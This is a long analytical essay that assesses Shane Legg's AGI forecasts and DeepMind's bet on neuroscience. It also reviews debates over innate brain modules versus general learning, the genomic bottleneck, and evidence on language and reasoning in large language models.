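Legg predicted in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, in December 2009, that roughly human-level AGI would most likely arrive in 2025. The mean of his forecast was later, at 2028, because he also gave a fair amount of probability to the 2030s. He was 90% sure it would come between 2018 and 2036.

A commenter, Carl Shulman, asked Legg how he could be so confident when other people with similar expertise disagreed. Legg replied that hardly anyone followed neuroscience, AGI and computing trends together, and that the few he had asked mostly agreed with him, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample. He also argued that each fact about the brain narrows the search for a working design, so the search shrinks exponentially as these facts accumulate.

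If each hint from the brain ruled out half of the remaining designs, ten hints would leave about one in a thousand. But the hints would narrow the search to designs that resemble the brain, and other designs may work just as well. For example, anyone who had taken the brain's loops as a hint would have ruled out the transformer.

Legg's dates have hardly moved since 1999:

| Year of forecast | When Legg expected human-level AI |
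|---|---|
| 1999 | About 2025 |
| 2009 | Most likely 2025, mean 2028, 90% range 2018 to 2036 |
| 2011 | 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| 2025 | 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 |

Fortune (2025) also gave Shane Legg's median forecast for AGI as 2028. He now defines AGI more precisely. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI, which he expects three to six years later, could achieve everything the human mind has, including new scientific theories and symphonies. To count as AGI, a system would have to pass tests of all the typical tasks, and then teams with full access to it would have to search for months without finding a weak point. The best models of late 2026 still couldn't do a research group's ordinary work to the standard of an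 employee, so they would probably not pass.

In 2009 Legg also predicted that when AGI arrived, skeptics would deny it. He was among those who thought it hadn't arrived in 2025. A September 2026 essay he wrote with James Manyika and Hassabis for the DeepMind Institute still begins, "As we near AGI".

### Hardware and the cortex

Legg based his dates partly on hardware. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020 on LINPACK, a standard test that uses high-precision arithmetic. Japan's Fugaku reached 4.4 × 10¹⁷ that year, and the American machine Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. Fugaku had already passed 10¹⁸ in 2020 using lower-precision arithmetic, which is good enough for neural networks.

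This was a good forecast, but Legg drew too strong a conclusion from the trend. He thought computing power was probably no longer holding AGI back, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would have occupied the fastest computer of 2009 for more than five years. He did expect faster machines to help people search for algorithms and to make inefficient ones usable. He had also read that graphics cards could train some large networks about 100 times as fast as ordinary processors, nearly three years before AlexNet made this widely known.

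He thought the cortex was the "really tough nut to crack", and suspected that neuroscientists studying it would be of little use to AGI for at least five years. He expected machine learning to supply a substitute within ten years, in the form of layered models that learn to generate sequences. He named several candidates, including deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabeled data, and slow feature analysis, which extracts slowly changing features from the input.

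None of these methods succeeded. When the ten years ended at the close of 2019, the closest system was OpenAI's GPT-2, a transformer that could write a few coherent paragraphs. Later transformers do fit Legg's general description, since they are many-layered networks that learn to generate sequences. He was right about the kind of model but expected it a few years too early. He had based this part of his forecast on machine learning, not neuroscience.

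At the end of 2011 Legg added that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and would solve a range of simple problems, including some new to it. The usual candidate for such a system is DeepMind's Gato, from May 2022, a single transformer with 1.2 billion weights that could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It was more than two years late and couldn't process sound. Some readers of the prediction think somebody could have built such a system by 2019, but nobody was trying very hard.

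### Temporal-difference learning

Legg was most impressed by the evidence that brains use *temporal-difference* (TD) learning. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) explains the idea with a weather forecaster who has to predict all week whether it will rain on Saturday. The forecaster gives a 50% chance on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. An ordinary learning method waits until Saturday to correct every forecast. A TD method raises the estimate for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is available, because the later forecast is usually better informed.

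For rewards, the method keeps a prediction V of the total reward still to come. At each step it calculates an error, δ, and uses it to correct the previous prediction:

δ = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

V(now) ← V(now) + α × δ

Here r is the reward just received. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less, and α sets how fast the system learns.

Suppose a light comes on and, after a short pause, a monkey gets a drop of juice worth 1. The discount factor γ is 1, the learning rate α is 0.5, and both predictions start at 0.

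1. On the first trial, nothing surprising happens between the light and the pause, so the error there is 0. Then the juice arrives, δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the prediction for the pause rises to 0.5.
2. On the second trial, moving from the light to the pause gives δ = 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the prediction for the light rises to 0.25. The juice is now less of a surprise (δ = 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5), and the prediction for the pause rises to 0.75.
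3. On the third trial, the prediction for the light rises to 0.5 and the one for the pause to 0.875.

After many trials both predictions are close to 1, so the juice produces almost no error. The light now produces an error of δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, because nothing predicted when it would come on. If the juice then doesn't arrive, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave in the same way. Before training, most of them fired a burst when the monkey received juice. After several days in which a light signaled that juice was available, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its normal rate at exactly the moment it was due. Dayan later supervised Legg at the Gatsby Unit.

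### The algorithm came before the dopamine findings

Arthur Samuel used an early form of TD learning in a checkers program he described in 1959. The program compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier evaluation. Sutton named the general method and analyzed it in 1988. Montague (1996) set out the dopamine theory using recordings that Wolfram Schultz and others had published between 1990 and 1993. By then Gerald Tesauro of IBM had used TD learning to train a backgammon program that played nearly as well as the best human players.

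Experiments on animal behavior came before Sutton's work, and Schultz and colleagues credit them with inspiring his TD learning algorithm. In one, a rat learns that a light means food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and the rat learns nothing about the sound because it already expects food when it sees the light. This suggests that animals learn from surprise rather than mere repetition, which is the central idea of TD learning.

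Samuel Gershman's argument that psychology had only a weak influence on temporal-difference (TD) learning depends on the claim that Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper did not use TD learning. But Sutton lists that paper among the earlier TD models of conditioning. The 1981 version was cruder than the later one, but similar enough to weaken Gershman's example. Psychology probably deserves some credit for TD learning, but the recordings of dopamine neurons came too late to have contributed.

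The dopamine findings gave Legg a reason to think that an existing algorithm belonged in an AGI. He said that many people had told him by then that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI.

DeepMind later found another case in which AI came first. Ordinary TD learning predicts only the average reward. In 2017 its researchers had success with a version that learns the whole range of possible rewards, using many predictors, some optimistic and some pessimistic. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020), in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, describe a search for the same thing in mice given unpredictable amounts of water. Some dopamine cells behaved as if a lot of water was coming and others as if only a little was, and the researchers could use the cells' firing to reconstruct roughly how the rewards varied. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson took this as a sign that AI research was on the right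 track. The result is encouraging, but the method had already worked well on Atari games and would have been just as useful if the mouse results had been different.

Legg also expected neuroscientists to settle within a year or so which of several versions of TD learning the brain uses. In 2026 they were still arguing over whether it uses TD learning at all. *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors* (Starkweather and Uchida, 2021) reviewed experiments that controlled dopamine neurons with light and found several kinds of support for the theory. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reported a result that the standard theory does not predict, from experiments in which mice learned that a tone meant sugar water. Mice that had a trial every minute or so needed about 94 trials to learn this, while mice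 that waited ten minutes between trials needed about 9. Both groups took about the same total time, so the extra trials did not help the first group learn any sooner.

Burke and colleagues think that the brain instead works backward from each reward to find out what came before it. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends the same theory against an experiment that seemed to favor forward prediction. If they are right, Legg took his best hint from a mistaken theory of the brain, though TD learning would still work in computers.

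### DeepMind's program of 2017

In their 2017 review, Hassabis and three coauthors listed what AI had already taken from neuroscience and what it might take next. They set no dates, but by 2026 it was possible to see which ideas had lasted.

Their best example was *experience replay*, which DeepMind used in the program that made it famous, a network that learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. The network used a form of TD learning, and the version published in 2015 reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. In 2011 Legg had said that human-level AI would be getting close once a machine could learn a really wide range of games this way *and* transfer what it understood from one to another. The Atari network met the first condition but not the second, because DeepMind trained a new copy for every game.

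Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a network that learns from them in order tends to adjust too much to the current situation and forget the rest. DeepMind's program stored its last million or so experiences and learned from random samples of them, a method called replay. In the brick-breaking game Breakout, the full system scored about 317, compared with about 10 without replay.

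The review traced replay to theories about the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. When a rat rests after running a maze, cells in its hippocampus fire again in patterns like those from the run, which may help the cortex to learn slowly from a single experience. But Long-Ji Lin had published experience replay for reinforcement learning in 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported their well-known evidence of replay in sleeping rats. Hints of replay in the brain had appeared in 1989, but Lin's reason for using it was practical, since it got more learning out of each experience. The hippocampus may well have inspired DeepMind to use replay, but the technique had already been invented without it.

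*Episodic memory* means remembering particular events. DeepMind built agents that stored individual situations and their outcomes, then repeated whatever had worked best in similar situations. These agents learned Atari games much faster than the original network at first, but slower learners overtook them with enough practice. In 2020, Agent57 became the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set, helped by a related kind of memory that it used to identify new situations worth exploring.

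The review also described a method for learning one task after another without forgetting. The method protects the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, as the brain is thought to protect some synapses. Developers of language models have mostly used a simpler remedy, mixing old data in with the new.

Attention was the most important idea on the list, since transformers depend on it. The review compared it to the way people look at one part of a scene at a time, and the two do loosely resemble each other. But Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues, who introduced the most influential version in 2014, were trying to fix a problem in machine translation. Translation networks had to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, and attention let them draw on individual words as needed.

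### The grid-cell dispute

DeepMind's most striking result from neuroscience came in 2018 and concerned *grid cells*, which researchers in Norway had discovered in rats in 2005. Each cell fires when the animal is at any of many points spaced regularly in a triangular pattern across the floor. Grid cells seem to help an animal track its position from its own movements.

Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind and University College London trained a recurrent network to track position from speed and direction of movement. They trained it to predict the activity of simulated *place cells*, each of which fires in one particular spot. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns, although nobody had programmed them to. An agent that used this network found its way through virtual mazes better than the comparison agents did, and took shortcuts when doors opened. It did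 worse when the researchers silenced the most grid-like units.

If an ordinary network develops grid cells just by learning to navigate, then grid cells are probably a good solution to navigation, and engineers have a reason to want them. In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete questioned whether learning to navigate is enough to produce grid cells. They trained thousands of similar networks with different settings. Nearly all learned to track their position, but few developed grid-like units. Those that did usually needed particular choices about the simulated place cells, such as a surrounding ring of inhibition, for which there is little evidence in real place cells. The spacing of the grid also depended on how wide the researchers had made the place cells.

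Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had published similar models, replied that most of the failures came from settings in which their own theory predicted no grids. That is a reasonable defense of the theory, but it also confirms that learning to navigate isn't enough to produce grids, because they depend on what the researchers train the network to output. Most of the networks in Schaeffer's study learned to navigate without grid cells, so an engineer can build a robot that finds its way around without them.

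### Branwen's verdict and the reasoning models

In 2023 Gwern Branwen wrote that everyone except Legg had been wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning, but Legg had been wrong about important things too. By his account, half of Legg's confidence came from the hardware trend and half from excitement about neuroscience. DeepMind was supposed to wait for enough computing power and then combine modules for memory, planning and reward. Instead, Branwen wrote, the field had forgotten or abandoned most of this research, and transformers drew even less on the brain than most designs do.

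Branwen's assessment is largely right about the 2017 program but less fair to Legg, who in 2009 expected little help from neuroscientists with the cortex. Legg did expect reinforcement learning to matter, and Branwen wrote before reinforcement learning became central to the best language models.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, its own reasoning model, with more details than OpenAI had given. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, starting from its V3 model, on many problems whose answers a program could check. The model's accuracy on a hard high-school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists reinforcement learning among the four drivers of AI progress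 that he had expected to keep working, and judges that all four have.

DeepSeek's method didn't use TD learning, though. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and training compared their scores. If one answer out of four is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. Training makes the right answer more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each wrong one less likely, in proportion to 0.25. DeepSeek also adjusted these numbers for how much the scores varied. Nothing predicts the reward partway through an answer, so there is no error signal like the one in dopamine neurons. There was no long-term replay memory either, because DeepSeek trained the model on each batch of answers and then discarded the batch. OpenAI's earlier method for training chatbots on human ratings did use TD errors. The developers of the strongest models of 2026 have published too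 little to show how much they use TD errors.

Reinforcement learning also came at a different stage than DeepMind had planned. The Atari network started with no prior training and learned everything from the score. R1 had first learned a great deal by predicting text, and reinforcement learning then made it much better at using what it had learned. Starting from nothing worked well for games, which a computer can play millions of times, but it didn't lead to general intelligence. Legg's 2009 sketch, which combined a powerful generative model in place of the cortex with reinforcement learning, is closer to how the reasoning models work than most of what DeepMind built in its first decade.

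### Verdicts

Legg's forecast of human-level AGI is *unresolved*. The year he thought most likely has passed without AGI by his own standard, but 2028 is still ahead and his range runs to 2036. His supercomputer forecast *failed* by two years, and his proto-AGI forecast failed by slightly more. The named substitutes for the cortex also failed.

His claim that reinforcement learning would be an important part of AGI has held up, if judged generously. He reasoned that a method at the core of a working intelligence was worth taking seriously, and this one was. It is still unclear whether temporal-difference (TD) learning in particular will matter.

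DeepMind bet that the best AI would come from borrowing ideas from neuroscience, and so far that bet has mostly failed. Replay was very useful for games, but the work on memory systems and grid cells had little influence on the language models that overtook them. If AGI does arrive around 2028, Legg will deserve credit for predicting the date, but neuroscience will have contributed less than he expected.

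## Innate modules or general learning

DeepMind's researchers often gave their early systems separate parts for memory, navigation and reward, partly because the brain seems to have such parts. Scientists have long disagreed about where the brain's parts come from. Some think that evolution produced many specialized modules for jobs such as recognizing faces or understanding speech, and that a mind needs most of them. Others think that a general learning system acquires nearly everything from experience, and that areas of the brain specialize because of the signals they happen to receive.

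These views lead to opposite predictions about AI. If minds depend on evolved modules, engineers will have to design many parts, but if they depend on general learning, engineers need one good learning method, a lot of data and a large enough computer.

### The evidence about brains

Innate modules would explain why human brains are organized so similarly. Korbinian Brodmann mapped the areas of the human cortex in 1909, and researchers still find much the same areas in the same places in almost everyone. Damage to a single area can also remove a single ability. People who lose the fusiform face area have lasting trouble recognizing faces.

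Newborn animals can do things they have had no time to learn. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador points out in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are ready to hunt from birth. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes, and a pup raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

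The best-known evidence for general learning is the ferret experiment that Jeff Hawkins popularized. In 2000, Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT described ferrets whose auditory cortex received signals from their eyes. Soon after the ferrets were born, the researchers had cut the nerves that normally carry sound signals to a relay station deep in the brain, and fibers from the eyes grew in to replace them. Cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, although they were arranged in a less orderly way than those in the visual cortex.

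A second experiment tested what the ferrets experienced. The researchers rewired one side of the brain and used the normal side to teach the ferrets to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. When the researchers then flashed a light that only the rewired side could process, the ferrets went to the light spout, so they apparently saw with their auditory cortex, though less sharply than normal.

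This shows that a piece of cortex can take on a new job, but not that cortex starts out blank. All of it may begin with the same useful circuit, as Vernon Mountcastle thought, and evolution may have improved that circuit over a very long time.

Research on faces is similarly hard to interpret. Zador cites monkeys that preferred faces the first time they saw any. But in 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces lacked the usual face areas and tended to look at hands rather than faces. So a brain area can depend on experience even if it appears in the same place in almost every monkey.

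Supporters of general learning also cite the size of the human brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in the liquid. She found that people have about as many neurons as expected for a primate with a brain that large. Our cortex has about 16 billion of them, nearly twice as many as a gorilla's or an orangutan's, but it looks like a scaled-up primate cortex. This suggests that human intelligence came largely from having more of the same machinery. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because counting cells wouldn't reveal a small but important change in their wiring.

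### Cannell's essay of 2015

Jacob Cannell, who later forecast AGI from the amount of computation in a human lifetime, drew conclusions about AI from this evidence in a 2015 essay. He contrasted what he called the universal learning hypothesis with the "evolved modularity" of the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. In his view, people are born with a learning system, a reward system, a rough layout for the brain and a few simple circuits, and they learn everything else.

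If the brain relies on general learning rather than innate modules, Cannell argued, engineers could reach AGI by running simple, general learning methods on fast hardware, without designing each mental ability by hand. The training data would determine what the system became, so the same kind of network could become a visual system or a speech recognizer. He thought AGI might arrive surprisingly soon, around when developers could train networks about as large as the brain. He also expected such an AI to think somewhat like a person, since it would learn from much the same world. For safety, he proposed testing each design in a simulated world that contained no computers, without letting the AI know it was in a simulation.

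Readers asked why, if everything is learned, the same abilities end up in the same places in everyone's brain. Cannell replied that this is mostly because of how the brain is wired. The visual cortex becomes visual because signals from the eyes arrive there, and the brain saves wiring by putting related functions close together. Readers also asked why another area doesn't take over when an injury destroys one. Cannell answered that this often happens, but that relearning a skill such as language takes about as long as learning it the first time. That is a reasonable explanation for partial recovery, but it works less well for people who never regain their speech after years of trying, and for the difficulty most adults have in learning a new language as well as a native speaker. Cannell attributed the adults' difficulty to children having more unused cortex.

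One critic predicted that, past a certain point, progress would come from better "machine vision" networks and better "natural language" networks, not from better neural networks in general. He noted that Geoffrey Hinton was trying to build three-dimensional geometry into vision networks, and that such a structure would be useless for language. Something close to the opposite happened. Transformers became the dominant architecture for language and then, as vision transformers, for much of computer vision, and developers now train single models on both text and pictures.

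Cannell was right about the general direction, but his essay's attempt to reverse-engineer the brain has aged less well. He thought a group of structures called the basal ganglia switched signals between areas of the cortex, and he saw the same principle in the gates of long short-term memory networks. He named two other designs with separate memory stores as early examples of universal learners. Transformers replaced all three designs. Their attention mechanism arguably also sends information where it is needed, but its inventors got the idea from a problem in translation.

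### Yudkowsky's warning about analogies

Cannell argued partly from resemblance, reasoning that because brains learn nearly everything with networks of simple units, large artificial networks should be able to do the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky had attacked this kind of inference seven years earlier in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (Yudkowsky, 2008), calling it "science by voodoo doll". He pointed out that earthworms also have neurons but aren't as smart as people. A computer chip can add because its designer understood addition and can show that the circuits carry it out, not because its beads of solder look a little like the beads on an abacus.

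In a companion post, *Failure By Analogy* (2008), Yudkowsky applied the point to estimates of computing power like Hans Moravec's. He suggested asking anyone who says that 10¹⁷ operations a second are enough for human-level intelligence to explain why without mentioning the brain. He thought they would have no answer, whereas the Wright brothers could have explained lift to a person who had never seen a bird.

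Some early readers objected that analogies are a good source of guesses, as long as people then test them. Yudkowsky agreed for mathematics, where a person can prove the guess afterward, but he thought analogies were nearly useless for building anything as complicated as a toaster oven.

His logic is sound, because two things that share one feature need not share another. But he also wrote that nobody should expect a neural network to think unless it was "fully as similar to human brains as individual human brains are to each other". No transformer is nearly that similar to a human brain. Critics have therefore cited the sentence as evidence that he missed the most important development in AI, and that people should be wary of his similar arguments about alignment.

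His defenders say that he was only criticizing a bad reason for optimism. They say a network might think for some other reason, but a person who expects it to think only because it resembles the brain needs the resemblance to be very close. They point to his example of the airplane, which flies without being much like a bird. They also note that much of his complaint about neural networks was that nobody understood how they worked, which he thought would make them dangerous. One defender concedes that he was wrong about the timing, as nearly everybody was in 2008, when neural networks could do little more than read digits.

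Yudkowsky's defenders are probably right about the argument he intended. But his other writing from that year makes it hard to believe he expected neural networks to succeed. He mocked their supporters for having promised a revolution for 30 years. He admired a robot that ran on about twenty artificial neurons, but only because its builders had studied each one and knew exactly what it did. He seems to have thought that engineers would need a deep understanding of intelligence before they could build it, and this turned out to be wrong. A critic offered the counterexample of the Montgolfier brothers, who wrongly believed that smoke lifted their balloons but still got them to fly. By 2023 Yudkowsky was warning that AI smarter than humanity might need no more than two further breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer.

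Developers eventually found a partial answer to his challenge. They measured how a network's errors fall as it gets more data and computing power, and used the trend to predict how well a larger network would do. This method doesn't involve brains. It predicts how well a model will guess the next word, but not which abilities will come with that.

### The size of the genome

Zador thought the genome showed that AI researchers were relying too much on learning. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, and the whole genome holds at most

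(3 × 10⁹) × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits,

or about 750 megabytes. To specify where a synapse leads, one has to pick out one neuron from about 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. For 10¹⁴ synapses this comes to

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The genome is therefore about 600,000 times too small to list the brain's connections, even if it encoded nothing else. (Zador rounds this to six orders of magnitude.) The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to list all the worm's connections. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so the list would need only about 9 bits per connection, or 8 kilobytes in total.

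Cannell had used the same fact to argue that people must learn nearly everything. Zador argued instead that inherited wiring rules give an animal most of its behavior at birth and let it learn the rest quickly. A short rule, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbors", can specify a great many connections, and evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to find good rules. He called the genome's limited capacity a "genomic bottleneck" and thought it was helpful, because only rules that work in many situations would fit through it.

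The arithmetic can't settle which of them is right, because it measures how much information the genome holds, not how useful it is. A few thousand well-chosen bits might save a child years of learning. One of Zador's examples of a short rule is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible. That is an instruction to learn, so it fits Cannell's view at least as well as Zador's.

Zador and others later turned the bottleneck into an algorithm, described in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. A small network stands in for the genome and generates the connections of a larger one. Suppose a layer joins 1,000 neurons to another 1,000, which takes a million weights. If each neuron has a 10-digit binary label, a small network can take the labels of two neurons (20 digits) and calculate the weight between them. With 50 hidden units, the small network needs only 20 × 50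 + 50 = 1,050 weights. Training improves it over many "generations", so that the large network works reasonably well before it has learned anything.

This is a clever way to compress a network, but the developers of large language models did not need it. The program that defines a model like DeepSeek's V3 would fit in a few megabytes, so the model starts with far less built-in information than a genome can hold. Zador had already suggested that training an artificial network corresponds to evolution and childhood together, since the network has to discover what an animal inherits. On that account, training on text gives a language model something like an inheritance, which it then uses to pick up new tasks from a few examples. But developers copy all the weights from one version of a model to the next, without passing them through a bottleneck.

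### What Zador and Marcus expected

In 2019 Zador wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. He said they were also far from matching a mouse, and could not build a nest, stalk prey or load a dishwasher. He doubted that "merely scaling up current approaches" would be enough. He argued that the abilities people demand from AI are so specifically human that only a machine structured similarly to a brain could have them.

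Zador also predicted the order in which AI would gain abilities. Mammals took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, whereas language and abstract reasoning appeared very recently, so he thought the step from a mouse's intelligence to a person's might be small. He concluded that engineers should aim for a mouse's intelligence first. Instead, AI systems reached expert level in mathematics and programming while robots were still bad at housework. Moravec, whom Zador quotes, had noticed long before that reasoning is easier to build into machines than movement. Zador wrongly assumed that reasoning had to be built on top of an animal's other skills.

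The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a more detailed case for built-in structure. In 2017 he debated the question with Yann LeCun at New York University, and the next year he published a list of things he thought an AI should start with. The list included the ideas that objects persist, that events have causes, and that a rule can apply to anything of a given type. His evidence came mainly from psychology. Babies seem to expect objects to persist before they have had much chance to learn this, and children readily apply a rule to words they have never heard. Marcus argued that deep learning would remain unreliable at reasoning and language unless engineers combined it with programs that manipulate symbols.

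He pointed out that even AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, did not start from nothing, because its designers had given it the rules and a method for searching through possible moves. This was a fair correction to some of the publicity about the program.

In 2022 Marcus proposed a bet with Elon Musk on five things that AI would not be able to do by 2029. AI would have to manage at least three of them for Musk to win:

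- follow a film and explain what is going on
- do the same for a novel
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check

The last is the clearest case so far, because Claude Fable 5.2 has done it for Fermat's Last Theorem. Handling one proof is not quite the same as handling any proof, but this one is among the most difficult in mathematics. Nobody built the ideas on Marcus's list into the model.

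Marcus replies that the success of today's systems supports combining neural networks with symbols, since they write and run ordinary programs and use proof checkers, which are purely symbolic. He has a point about the value of such tools. But a large network that learned almost everything from data still selects what to prove and which tool to use, and that is the part where he had expected problems.

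### Language and thought

Language models allow a more specific test, because neuroscientists have good evidence that language and reasoning depend on different parts of the brain. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) used this evidence in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* to judge what such models could become.

When people read sentences in a brain scanner, a set of areas usually on the left side of the brain becomes active. The same areas show little activity when people do arithmetic, follow a computer program or listen to music. Logic and mathematics activate a different set, even when the problem is in words. Some people who lose almost all their language to a stroke, both speaking and understanding, can still play chess, do sums and work out what causes what.

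Mahowald and colleagues therefore distinguished *formal* competence (getting the grammar and wording right) from *functional* competence (using language to reason, keep track of a situation or understand other people). They thought that learning to predict words had given models formal competence but not reliable functional competence. GPT-4, for instance, could do arithmetic with small numbers but often failed with large ones. They suggested, based on the brain evidence, that a model that uses language well in real life would have to be modular, with different machinery for language and for thought. Engineers could design the parts separately, or the parts might form during training.

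*Large Language Models* (2023), an essay about debates over these systems, slightly overstates the researchers' view when it sums it up as models having mastered language but not thought. The researchers said explicitly that functional competence was not out of reach for systems that learn from language, since so much human knowledge is available in text. They also accepted that a system without separate modules could in theory behave like one that has them.

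Another objection, raised in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023), is that two abilities may use separate brain networks in an adult without having developed separately. A child might need language to learn to reason, even if an adult who loses language can still reason. Scans of adults and studies of stroke patients show only what an ability depends on after a person has acquired it, while the question for AI is how a system can acquire it.

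DeepSeek's work on reasoning models comes close to a direct test of whether reasoning needs its own module. The V3 model had learned mainly by predicting text, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on competition mathematics from about 16% to over 70%. So Mahowald and colleagues were right that predicting text was not enough to make a model reason reliably. But DeepSeek achieved this gain by training the same network with a different reward, without adding a reasoning module.

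The 16% may also understate how much reasoning the model learned from text prediction. If a model has a 16% chance of solving a problem, it has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 20 tries (1 − 0.84²⁰). In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared several models before and after reinforcement learning. Given enough tries, the models solved as many problems before this training as after it, and often more. Reinforcement learning seems to have made these models much better at choosing lines of reasoning they could already produce. It is less clear whether this is true of the longer training developers use now.

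Training might still have divided the network into a language part and a reasoning part. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for such a division in five models. They chose five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional ones. For each task they looked for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that is enough to do the task. To test a circuit, they gave the model a phrase such as "The keys on the cabinet" and replaced all activity outside the circuit with activity from a phrase that calls for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet". If the model still gave "are" a higher probability than "is", the circuit was enough for the task.

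The circuits for formal tasks overlapped very little with those for functional tasks, as the brain evidence would suggest. But they also overlapped very little with one another, so there was no single language network like the brain's. On a second measure, the models looked somewhat more like brains, because a circuit for one formal task could do other formal tasks better than functional ones. Hanna and colleagues concluded that some separation may be emerging, but it is far from the clean division that brain scans show.

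### How much data children and models need

Children learn a language from far fewer words than models do. Mahowald and colleagues discuss BabyLM, a competition for models trained on only 10 million or 100 million words, roughly the range a child hears by age ten. The table uses the upper figure of 100 million words and counts a token as three quarters of a word.

| Learner | Training data | Multiple of a ten-year-old's |
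|---|---|---|
| Child, by age ten | Up to 100 million words | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion tokens | About 2,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 14.8 trillion tokens | About 110,000 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion tokens | About 270,000 |

A child who hears 10 million words a year would need 2.7 million years to hear all of Qwen3's training data. The developers of the strongest models of 2026 have mostly kept the size of their training data secret, but the published figures show that developers improved their models partly by training them on more text, which widened the gap between how much language a model gets and how much a child hears.

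Qwen3 was trained on more data than a child receives partly because it had more to learn. Its data covered 119 languages and far more facts than any child knows. Grammar alone seems to need much less data. The best entry in the 2023 BabyLM competition, trained on far less text, did very well at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, so most of Qwen3's trillions of extra tokens probably go toward knowledge and reasoning.

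LeCun has argued that children receive more data than language models do, because they can see. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds. If 2 million nerve fibers from the eyes each carry 10 bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly 50 times the text in a training set of 10 trillion tokens. But successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so most of those bytes contain very little new information. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk well, so vision can't be the main reason that children need so few words.

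The data gap could still come from inborn structure, a better learning rule, or children's ability to ask questions and try things out. Zador argues for inborn structure, and the gap is probably the best remaining evidence for it. As a forecast about AI, though, his argument depended on developers running out of data or money before their models became useful, and that didn't happen.

### The 2026 workshop's three gaps

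In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation brought together about seventy researchers and program managers to discuss what neuroscience could still offer AI. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a paper from April 2026, Zador, Fellous and colleagues made a new prediction, that three gaps between AI and animals are "unlikely to close through scaling alone".

The first gap is in handling the physical world. AI can pass the bar exam, they write, but it can't clear a dinner table and wash the dishes. No system could crack an egg, separate the yolk and make an omelet in an unfamiliar kitchen. They attribute this partly to robots' bodies. A human fingertip has about 240 touch sensors per square centimeter, and engineers usually design a robot's body and its controller separately.

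The second gap is that most models stop learning when their training ends, whereas a doctor improves with every patient. Developers let models look things up and remember longer conversations, but Zador and colleagues call these workarounds. They recommend several memory systems that learn at different speeds, as the hippocampus and cortex are thought to do. They also say that a language model has no internal signal when it is making something up. That is too strong, because researchers at Anthropic found in 2022 that large models could often estimate fairly well whether they knew an answer.

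The third gap is efficiency. Zador and colleagues put the energy to train a leading model at about 50 gigawatt-hours. A 20-watt brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years, so one training run uses as much energy as about 9,500 brains do in that time. This comparison makes AI look less efficient than it is, because millions of people can use copies of one trained model, while every person must learn from the beginning.

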